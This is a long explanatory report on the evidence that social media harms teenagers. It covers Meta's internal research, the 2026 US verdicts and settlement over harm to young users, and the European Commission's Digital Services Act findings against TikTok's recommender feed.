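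The filing gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so the pilot adds little to the science. It is more relevant to whether the company was candid. In December 2020, a few months after the pilot, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with depression, and the company answered "No". The pilot doesn't prove that this was a lie, as the districts claim, because nothing in the filing's description suggests it examined teenage girls. But the senators had asked what the company was able to find out, and its staff had already matched people's answers to records of their behaviour for the 2018 survey of problematic use.

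### What outside researchers have measured

Most outside research compares how much teenagers use social media with how they feel. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. A second study that year followed British teenagers over eight years and again found very small effects. Orben told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that, "taken on average", the level of concern was overblown.

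Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, the psychologists who have done most to argue that social media harms the young, reply that such averages hide the effect. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, argues that the link is much stronger when researchers look at heavy social media use rather than all screen use, depression or anxiety rather than all kinds of wellbeing, and girls rather than everybody. The districts' filing cites a finding that teenagers aged 13 to 16 who spent three to six hours a day on social media had a 60 percent higher relative risk of problems such as anxiety and depression a year later.

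A good part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic, because these seemingly conflicting numbers can describe the same data. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and 16 percent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Heavy users then have a 60 percent higher risk of depression, but heavy use explains only 0.8 percent of the variation in who is depressed.

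Neither statistic establishes causation, since depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed. In a newsletter by Jason Feifer, the psychologist Candice Odgers says that teenagers' own opinions are a poor guide to harm, citing a 2020 study she co-wrote. Most of the teenagers in the study said that phones or social media harmed their mental health, but the researchers found little or no connection once they measured use objectively.

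Natural experiments give better evidence of causation. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre (2023) compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with national wellbeing and found no such harm, but countries differ in so many other ways that a small effect could easily go undetected.

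Randomised trials offer the cleanest comparison. Hunt Allcott and co-authors paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Leaving improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment in 2020, published in 2025, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control groups left for only one week. A 2025 review by Burnell and colleagues, which After Babel cites, pooled trials in which people cut back for a sustained period and found an average improvement of about 0.22 standard deviations.

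| Evidence | Effect on wellbeing or mental health, in standard deviations | Chance that a random person with less social media does better than one with more |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook reaches colleges | 0.085 | 52.4% |
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| Six weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 | 51.7% |
| Six weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 | 51.2% |
| Pooled reduction trials, 2025 review | 0.22 | 56.2% |

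The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and 50 percent would mean no effect. All five results point towards harm, which is hard to dismiss as coincidence. The pooled figure may be the least reliable, because small trials that find no effect often go unpublished. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of experiments found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, though Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch dispute his methods.

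The main weakness of this evidence is the participants' age. The trials in 2018 and 2020 recruited adults, and the natural experiment involved college students, so the best causal evidence applies only indirectly to 13-year-olds. In the 2020 trial, women under 25 seemed to account for most of the Instagram effect, but this result was exploratory. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a trial in 23 countries in which more than 8,000 people are expected to cut back on social media for two weeks or serve as controls. Data collection runs through 2026.

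### Where the two sides part

An average effect of 0.09 standard deviations could mean that social media makes every teenager very slightly worse off, or that it makes a tenth of them worse off by 0.9 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest. A trial that reports only the average can't show which is true. If 10 percent of teenagers would be depressed without social media, the figure rises to 11.7 percent in the first case. In the second it rises to about 12.5 percent, and more than a third of the susceptible group are depressed.

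Both sides accept that social media affects some teenagers more than others, which Common Sense Media's *Double-Edged Sword* (2024) calls "differential susceptibility". Orben said in The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) that the science was not yet precise enough. The sceptics mostly conclude that help should go to the vulnerable minority, but Haidt and Rausch think that minority is large enough to justify keeping all children off social media until 16. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, similarly argues in WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) that even an effect of 0.09 could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

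Haidt's side has a good argument that trials miss part of the harm. Somebody who quits Instagram alone may miss out on plans that her friends make there. Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors asked American college students how much money they would need to give up the apps for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, but both averages fell below zero if most other students on campus quit too. Many users would apparently have paid for everyone, including themselves, to be off the apps. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges should capture such group effects, since whole campuses gained access together, yet its estimate is no larger than that of the 2018 trial. Students in 2005 used Facebook far less than teenagers use Instagram and TikTok now.

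Researchers disagree more sharply about whether social media caused the decline in young people's well-being over time. Twenge argued in 2017 that teenagers' mental health collapsed just as they acquired smartphones. Haidt and Rausch add that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. But *Happiness and social media* (2026) points out that outside the West, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although they use social media just as much. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that among British and Irish girls, moving from low to high belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. This comparison is correlational, and schools can't easily make students feel they belong, but it is a reason to doubt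 that social media explains most of the decline.

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the safety of social media by the civil-trial standard of whether harm is more likely than not, because wrongly calling it safe would do far more damage than wrongly calling it dangerous. By that standard, the evidence suggests some harm, though how much is still uncertain.

 

They also disagree about the word "addiction". Meta's staff avoided it. When one asked whether to use it for problematic use, the answer was "we would never want to say that!" Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks it may fit the few people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority. She worries that using it for everyone weakens the case against the platforms. The charge of manipulation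 doesn't depend on the word. In a 2023 Meta study of 4,000 American teenagers, 28 percent reported difficulty controlling their use of Instagram. Few of them would meet a clinical definition of addiction, but their scrolling could still be the kind of mistake Noggle describes.

### How much of this is the recommender?

Deactivating Instagram removes the ranked feed, but also friends' photos, private messages, like counts and adverts, so a deactivation trial measures the effect of losing all of them together. The college study is even less useful for judging recommenders, because Facebook had no news feed until September 2006. Students apparently became unhappy by comparing their lives with their classmates', without an algorithm choosing what they saw.

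Tests of single features are more informative. In Project Daisy, which *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reconstructs from the leaked documents, the company tried hiding the number of likes on posts. The Journal reported that this did not improve teenagers' overall wellbeing. Notifications look more important. Meta found that two thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use started a session from a notification. Its researchers also associated a feeling of low control with notifications and with Reels and the Explore page, which a recommender fills, but this may be because people who struggle to stop use these features more.

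The most direct evidence about recommendations comes from a Meta study that Reuters reported in October 2025. Researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. Among those who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5 percent of the content they saw was related to eating disorders or focused on bodies in similar ways, compared with 3.3 percent for the other teenagers. A system that learns from attention would produce this pattern if unhappy teenagers linger on such posts. But the posts could also have caused the unhappiness, or the teenagers could have followed accounts that publish them, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

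An experiment could test whether Instagram's ranking harms teenagers by giving a randomly chosen group a different ranking for several months and changing nothing else. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but they were meant to reduce political hostility, not to protect teenagers who dislike their bodies. Meta already has the tools to test a ranking on Instagram that is meant to protect these teenagers.

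### When the company holds the data

If such a test goes badly, Meta stands to lose viewing time and face lawsuits and new laws. Its researchers knew this. Those working on the 2023 study of teenagers got permission to begin after a dispute that went up to senior leaders and lawyers. One of them asked colleagues to avoid a catchy acronym because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

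Secrecy distorts the evidence in both directions. Raychoudhury explained that internal slides highlight the worst results because their purpose is to find problems, so leaks probably make Instagram look worse than the full record would. Meta's releases favour reassuring results. Leaks and court papers include 31 relevant Meta studies from 2018 to 2024, by After Babel's count, but outsiders can't know how many others exist or what they found.

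Sponsors of many drug trials must report the results, favorable or not, but no such rule applied to Project Mercury. The 2020 deactivation experiment shows the difference that control over publication can make. It examined almost the same question in the same year, with Meta's cooperation, but the outside academics had the final say over what they published. Their finding that people felt slightly better without Facebook and Instagram is now public, along with its sample sizes and margins of error, so anyone can dispute it.

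## The 2026 verdicts and settlement over harm to young users

A lawsuit can make a company's research public even if the company objects. In early 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles heard weeks of evidence about what Meta knew of its effects on young users, and both found against the company. By the end of August, Meta had agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, while denying any wrongdoing.

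### From two verdicts to a settlement

| 2026 | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury finds that Meta misled the public | $375 million |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million |
| June | Los Angeles judge refuses to overturn the verdict | |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge rules that Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million |
| August | Appeals ruling lets thousands of other suits proceed | |
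| 26 August | Meta settles with the states | Up to $17.1 billion |

The New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its apps. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the apps because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. By comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

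The Los Angeles case was brought by a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to the companies' apps as a child. Her $6 million award is tiny for Meta and Google, but her case was a "bellwether", a test case meant to show how juries would treat similar claims. According to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the same California proceeding contained more than 3,000 cases and a federal one contained over 3,000 more. At $6 million each, 6,000 cases would cost the companies $36 billion. Many would be worth less or fail, but the potential total helps explain why the companies have since avoided juries.

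The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

### Suing over design instead of posts

The companies' main legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. If a post encourages a girl to starve herself, her parents can sue the person who wrote it but usually not Instagram.

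The plaintiffs therefore sued over Meta's own conduct. New Mexico's first claim was about Meta's own statements to the public. The other claims were about design, and treated an app as a product that can be defective however people use it. On this theory, infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and like counts can harm a teenager even if every post she sees is lawful.

Courts have mostly accepted the distinction. They ask whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over Snapchat's "Speed Filter" and a reward system that together encouraged dangerous behaviour, because Snap had designed both. Nevada's highest court reasoned in 2025 that TikTok could have a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, separate from any duty to remove videos. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts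 ruled that Section 230 doesn't automatically protect companies from claims about design, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that this theory treats editorial choices as defects and leaves Section 230 with little to protect. An editor also decides what goes on the front page and tries to keep people reading. If any such choice can count as a design feature, lawyers can rewrite almost any complaint about posts as a complaint about the software that displayed them. The harm must also depend partly on what the posts contain, because infinite scroll wouldn't keep anyone awake if the posts were blank.

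This objection is weak against claims about notifications, which can wake a teenager whatever their content, but much stronger against claims about ranking, because choosing which posts to show is close to what publishers do. Another federal appeals court reached a different conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers other people's speech, did not apply. But a company that loses Section 230 protection on these grounds can argue that the First Amendment protects its feed, as companies have done in challenges to state laws.

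### What the New Mexico judge changed

In May, after the jury's verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's public-nuisance claim without a jury. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but not to shut down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it in ruling against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

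He preferred the state's experts on the disputed science and found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement in ways that harmed teenagers. An internal presentation from 2020 had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". According to another, from 2023, engagement terms especially drove the ranking for teenagers. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, said that Meta could instead ask users more often what they valued, or measure value over the long run. Narayanan had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments.

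Yet the judge left the feed's ranking alone:

| Feature | Order for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with exceptions for messages and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Suggested accounts | Meta may not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected to |
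| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

Biedscheid agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and ranking helped cause compulsive use, but he refused to restrict them because an order affecting how users see other people's posts could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to impose limits on Meta alone when its competitors use the same features, and he called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational".

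His point about competitors is reasonable, but his legal argument is awkward. He treated these features as design, separate from content, when holding Meta liable, but as too closely tied to content for a court to change when deciding the remedy. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* suggests that this restraint might please Masnick and the law professor Eric Goldman, who had worried that the case would undermine Section 230. The restraint is much less reassuring for anyone who expected the design theory to lead to changes in the feed.

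The time limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, is also loose. It will mostly affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1 percent of the state's teenagers on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there.

The $567 million is meant to pay for cleaning up the nuisance, not to compensate victims. Of that, $420 million would go towards treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared responsibility. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News.

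Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state's plan would have let the monitor decide both what to measure and how much harm was acceptable. Instead, Meta must report to the court twice a year. It must also keep its data library open to qualified researchers. University boards similar to institutional review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which methods are ethical. Meta's own experiments on its users still don't need such approval.

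### What Meta agreed to

In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, finding that the two sides disagreed about facts that a trial would have to resolve. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August. The states were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026). Meta settled eight days into the trial. Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers closely about the details of the deal and approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

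Meta's count of 52 attorneys general includes Texas, which made its own deal for more than $1 billion. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land (2026) added up the agreement's payment schedules and got $17.2 billion, slightly more than the states announced. About $459 million of this settles older complaints about Facebook data and Cambridge Analytica, not harm to teenagers.

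Roughly $5 billion depends on other companies. Meta owes it only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits and age checks, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also owe the states comparable sums. If the three companies come under equivalent limits, Meta's own also tighten:

| | Meta alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube have equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for teenagers | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour on each app |
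| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Total payments | About $12.2 billion | About $17.2 billion, if the payment conditions are also met |

Only a parent can loosen the limits, which must be in place by late February 2027. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. The exemption for long videos lets a teenager finish a documentary, but PPC Land points out that it also gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

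The agreement changes the feed mainly by adding choices. By late December, teenagers must be able to choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Meta has to offer it soon after someone opens an account and again every 90 days, without favouring either answer. People whom Meta moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent much less time on its apps, so the option could matter a great deal if many teenagers accept it. But they would have to give up the recommendations voluntarily, which the people in 2020 did not. Autoplay stays on until a teenager or parent turns it off.

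The agreement omits infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It also doesn't specify what the default ranking should optimise. The closest provision is a promise to keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are harmless individually but may be harmful in bulk, such as those about dieting or muscular bodies. This is a sensible response to Meta's finding that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies saw far more of this material, but Meta says it already interrupts such exposure on Instagram.

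### Checking everybody's age

The limits will work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must estimate the age of every user in the participating states. If it uses commercial software, that software may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must give them a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

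The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the settlement a bad deal for everybody (EFF, 2026). It objects that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for children, and that Meta will have to collect more information about its users to enforce the rules. Teenagers who want looser limits must link their account to a parent's, which shows the parent whom they are messaging. This could endanger, for example, a gay teenager with hostile parents.

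The Massachusetts attorney general says that users won't have to provide government identification. That reduces the loss of privacy, but estimating age without documents still means analysing people's faces or behaviour. Any age limit involves some loss of privacy. Changing the default feed for everyone would avoid this, but the states did not obtain that change.

### The auditor as an ethical reviewer

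An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can interview staff and can request and examine raw data, internal documents and messages, the kind of material Frances Haugen had to copy before she left the company.

The auditor reports once a year, after giving Meta 30 days to comment on a draft. If the auditor identifies a serious weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan, get the auditor's approval and begin work within 90 days. Meta can ignore the auditor's other recommendations, though a public summary will disclose whether it adopted them. The first summary is due in late 2027 at the earliest. The full reports stay confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would therefore be unlikely to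 see the data.

Unlike an institutional review board, the auditor checks after the fact whether Meta has followed the agreement. Suppose Meta tests a ranking formula that makes teenagers comment more and feel worse. If the formula breaks none of the agreement's terms, the auditor can't stop the test or the launch. But the auditor will receive figures on how often teenagers have harmful experiences on the apps, and might notice an increase.

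Meta may also withhold documents covered by legal privilege from the auditor, and Law360 reports that Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns at the approval hearing about how the company was handling privilege. The agreement forbids Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features for teenagers, which is close to what the New Mexico jury punished it for. But the audit doesn't cover that ban, and the states can enforce it only if most of the committee agrees. The audits end after five reports, although most of Meta's other obligations last ten years.

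### Protection or self-regulation?

Supporters see the settlement as a large practical gain. Mick Tobin of the advocacy group Young People's Alliance said that young people had demanded these design protections for years. Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay called the changes, especially those protecting sleep, the most significant anyone had yet won from Meta. His view fits the evidence that much problematic late-night use started with a notification.

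In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the settlement a "Trojan horse". He thinks Meta saw regulation coming and steered it towards self-regulation, which companies tend to capture. He also said he could see no monitoring of internal data, but he had had only an hour to read the agreement, and his claim is inconsistent with the auditor's powers. His claim that the agreement imposes no general duty of care is better supported, because it requires Meta to follow a list of rules rather than assess whether its apps are safe.

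Lawrence also worries that the terms will keep out new social networks that don't depend on engagement. The agreement makes this less likely than he suggests, because it counts a newcomer only if the service has at least 5 million American teenage users a month and they spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it.

Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Hendrix that the deal leaves personalisation, the main driver of Meta's business, largely unchanged. This is the most important criticism for anyone who blames the recommendation algorithm, because a teenager who keeps the default settings will get the same kind of feed as before, for up to two hours a day. The settlement does much to address any harm from lost sleep and the amount of use, but little to address any harm from what the algorithm shows unhappy teenagers.

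### The price

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $700 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in the full $17.1 billion in 24 days and the guaranteed $12.2 billion in 17. Spread over ten years, the full amount is $1.7 billion a year, about 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly two thirds of its profit in the quarter before, so Jain went too far in calling the sum "a rounding error". But the payments are small enough for the business to continue unchanged, and they are less than a tenth of what the states had sought. The limits on use could cost Meta more than the payments or very little, depending on how much time teenagers spend on its apps now and how many parents lift the limits.

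### The rivals and the remaining cases

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". This is a fair point, and Biedscheid made a similar one about age checks. Wider adoption would also benefit Meta, since its competitors would otherwise gain any viewing time it lost. Meta's appeal left out Snap, although the agreement requires all three companies to take part.

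EFF notes that the contingent $5 billion gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other companies. The agreement also discourages leniency, because a state that gives a competitor easier terms must offer Meta equally favourable ones. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million, and Massachusetts is still suing TikTok.

The settlement doesn't affect claims by individuals or school districts, but few of the test cases have reached a jury. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with a Florida teenager before a trial planned for July, and the teenager then dropped the case against Meta. The next trial, involving two teenagers from Mississippi and Illinois, was due to open in early November, but TikTok and YouTube settled, then Meta, and finally Snap on the morning of 2 November, all on confidential terms.

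Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially because it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid a massive verdict. Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, observed that when test cases settle, they don't help anyone estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Settlements also keep evidence out of public view. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that has long criticised Snap, believes the company settled to prevent the release of thousands of internal documents.

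## TikTok and the European Union's risk assessments

American juries judged Meta's apps after children had used them for years. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to check their own services for risks of harm every year, whether or not anyone sues, and to reduce the risks they find. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. In the last set, the Commission objected to how TikTok chooses which videos to show users.

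### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put TikTok in this group in April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

Each year, the company first assesses the systemic risks of its own service. Article 34 covers four kinds of risk: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections and public debate; and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The company must consider how its recommender system's design affects these risks. Article 35 then requires it to reduce them with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing its rules, default settings or recommender system.

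Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks at least once a year whether the company has met its obligations. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information.

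Article 38 requires every recommender system on a very large platform to have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what somebody will like. TikTok's option shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, but users have to find the setting and switch it on.

Article 40 lets approved researchers apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and gives researchers a separate right to public data. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

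If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings. The company can then examine the evidence and reply, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. The Commission can rule that the company has broken the law only after these steps. EUbusiness notes that any fine must reflect how serious the breach was, how often it was repeated and how long it lasted, up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, but *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. On that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

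### One risk in TikTok's 2025 report

A recommender chooses the videos in TikTok's "For You" feed partly from how the user responded to earlier ones. Somebody who watches several videos about dieting is likely to get more of them. Critics call this a rabbit hole, while TikTok calls it "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces how the company dealt with it in its 2025 risk assessment.

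In that document, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use. For adults, however, it attributes the risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which places responsibility on the users rather than the feed.

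TikTok gives a single set of ratings to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes Concentrated Content, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely, so the risk is Medium-High before mitigation. After mitigation, TikTok rates the risk as Medium. The same ratings cover 13-year-olds and adults, so a reader can't tell whether TikTok thinks it now shows teenagers fewer runs of dieting videos or has just become better at removing dangerous challenges.

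TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is a set of "dispersion models", which are supposed to keep the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, such as extreme dieting or mental health struggles. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It could use the term dispersion for rules with very different effects. Suppose the feed would otherwise show a teenager 40 dieting videos in every 100. A rule against showing two in a row would let all 40 through, because the feed could put other videos between them, while a rule that allowed only one in any five would cut the number to 20.

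To support the Medium rating, TikTok cites the videos it removed after user reports. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. As Isola points out, the number of removals can't show whether somebody still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

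TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. That is less than 6 percent of 45 million, the number of EU users at which these rules apply to a service, and TikTok has many more users than that. The figure also doesn't show how those people's feeds changed. Someone who filters out one dieting hashtag may still get similar videos under another.

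To find out whether repeated exposure fell, TikTok would have to count the similar videos people received in a session and compare users with and without the dispersion models. It seems to have been able to do this. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company had withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide.

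A control group is the right way to measure whether a safeguard works, but this one is hard to justify with Michelle Meyer's defence of A/B tests, which depends on nobody knowing that one version is worse. Although TikTok may not have known how well its changes worked, it had designed them because it thought the existing feed could hurt people.

Outsiders have to rely on cruder tests. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People’s Mental Health* (2025) draws on an investigation in which Amnesty researchers set up accounts posing as 13-year-olds and signalled an interest in mental health. Within 20 minutes, more than half of the videos in the feed were about mental health struggles. The investigation shows how quickly the feed can narrow for a user who behaves this way, but it doesn't measure how many real teenagers do.

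### The figures TikTok kept to itself

In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the risk assessments that TikTok and Meta filed in Europe with internal documents from the American lawsuits. They found that the companies tracked the effects of their safety features in detail but left most of the resulting data out of their European reports.

The clearest example is TikTok's screen-time tools, which its 2024 assessment presented as one of two key initiatives to promote responsible digital habits. According to the lawsuit documents, the company's head of research and development was prepared to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" among groups such as minors and excessive users, and staff had to check that the tools didn't reduce it by more than that. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on the app. For a teenager at that level, a 5 percent drop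 would be about 12 minutes, leaving 3 hours and 50 minutes a day.

In an A/B test, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. One employee commented that the test might reduce advertising revenue. TikTok's limit resembles the one Meta placed on the team that vetted suspicious advertisers, except that TikTok measured the effect of safety measures in minutes of use rather than revenue.

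TikTok's studies found that 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15 and 25 percent of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Another document described minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively", but TikTok's safeguards depend largely on users choosing to limit their own use. Meta's staff correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break.

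The plaintiffs selected most of these documents, and many are undated, cover only the United States or predate TikTok's current features. It is therefore hard to judge from them how well the 2025 safeguards work in Europe, but they are strong evidence that TikTok could have reported something more useful than the number of people who had set up a keyword filter.

### Addictive design and the protection of minors

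On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the DSA. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), constantly rewarding people with new videos can shift their brains into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The lawsuit documents show that TikTok had been measuring night-time use, which makes that omission hard to excuse.

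The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards inadequate because users can easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wants TikTok to switch off features such as infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. An EU official quoted by RTÉ said investigators had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk assessments.

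TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available. In July, the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings, on how TikTok protects minors' accounts. In *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, Chan (2026) writes that these findings concern children's privacy.

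### The rabbit-hole findings

The third set followed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily finds that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

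Officials told reporters that they had used TikTok's documents and data, and that psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design had helped them study about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. One official called these the "least harmful" category. The case is therefore about repetition rather than videos TikTok should have deleted. Officials also said that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken this kind of action against an engagement-based recommender before.

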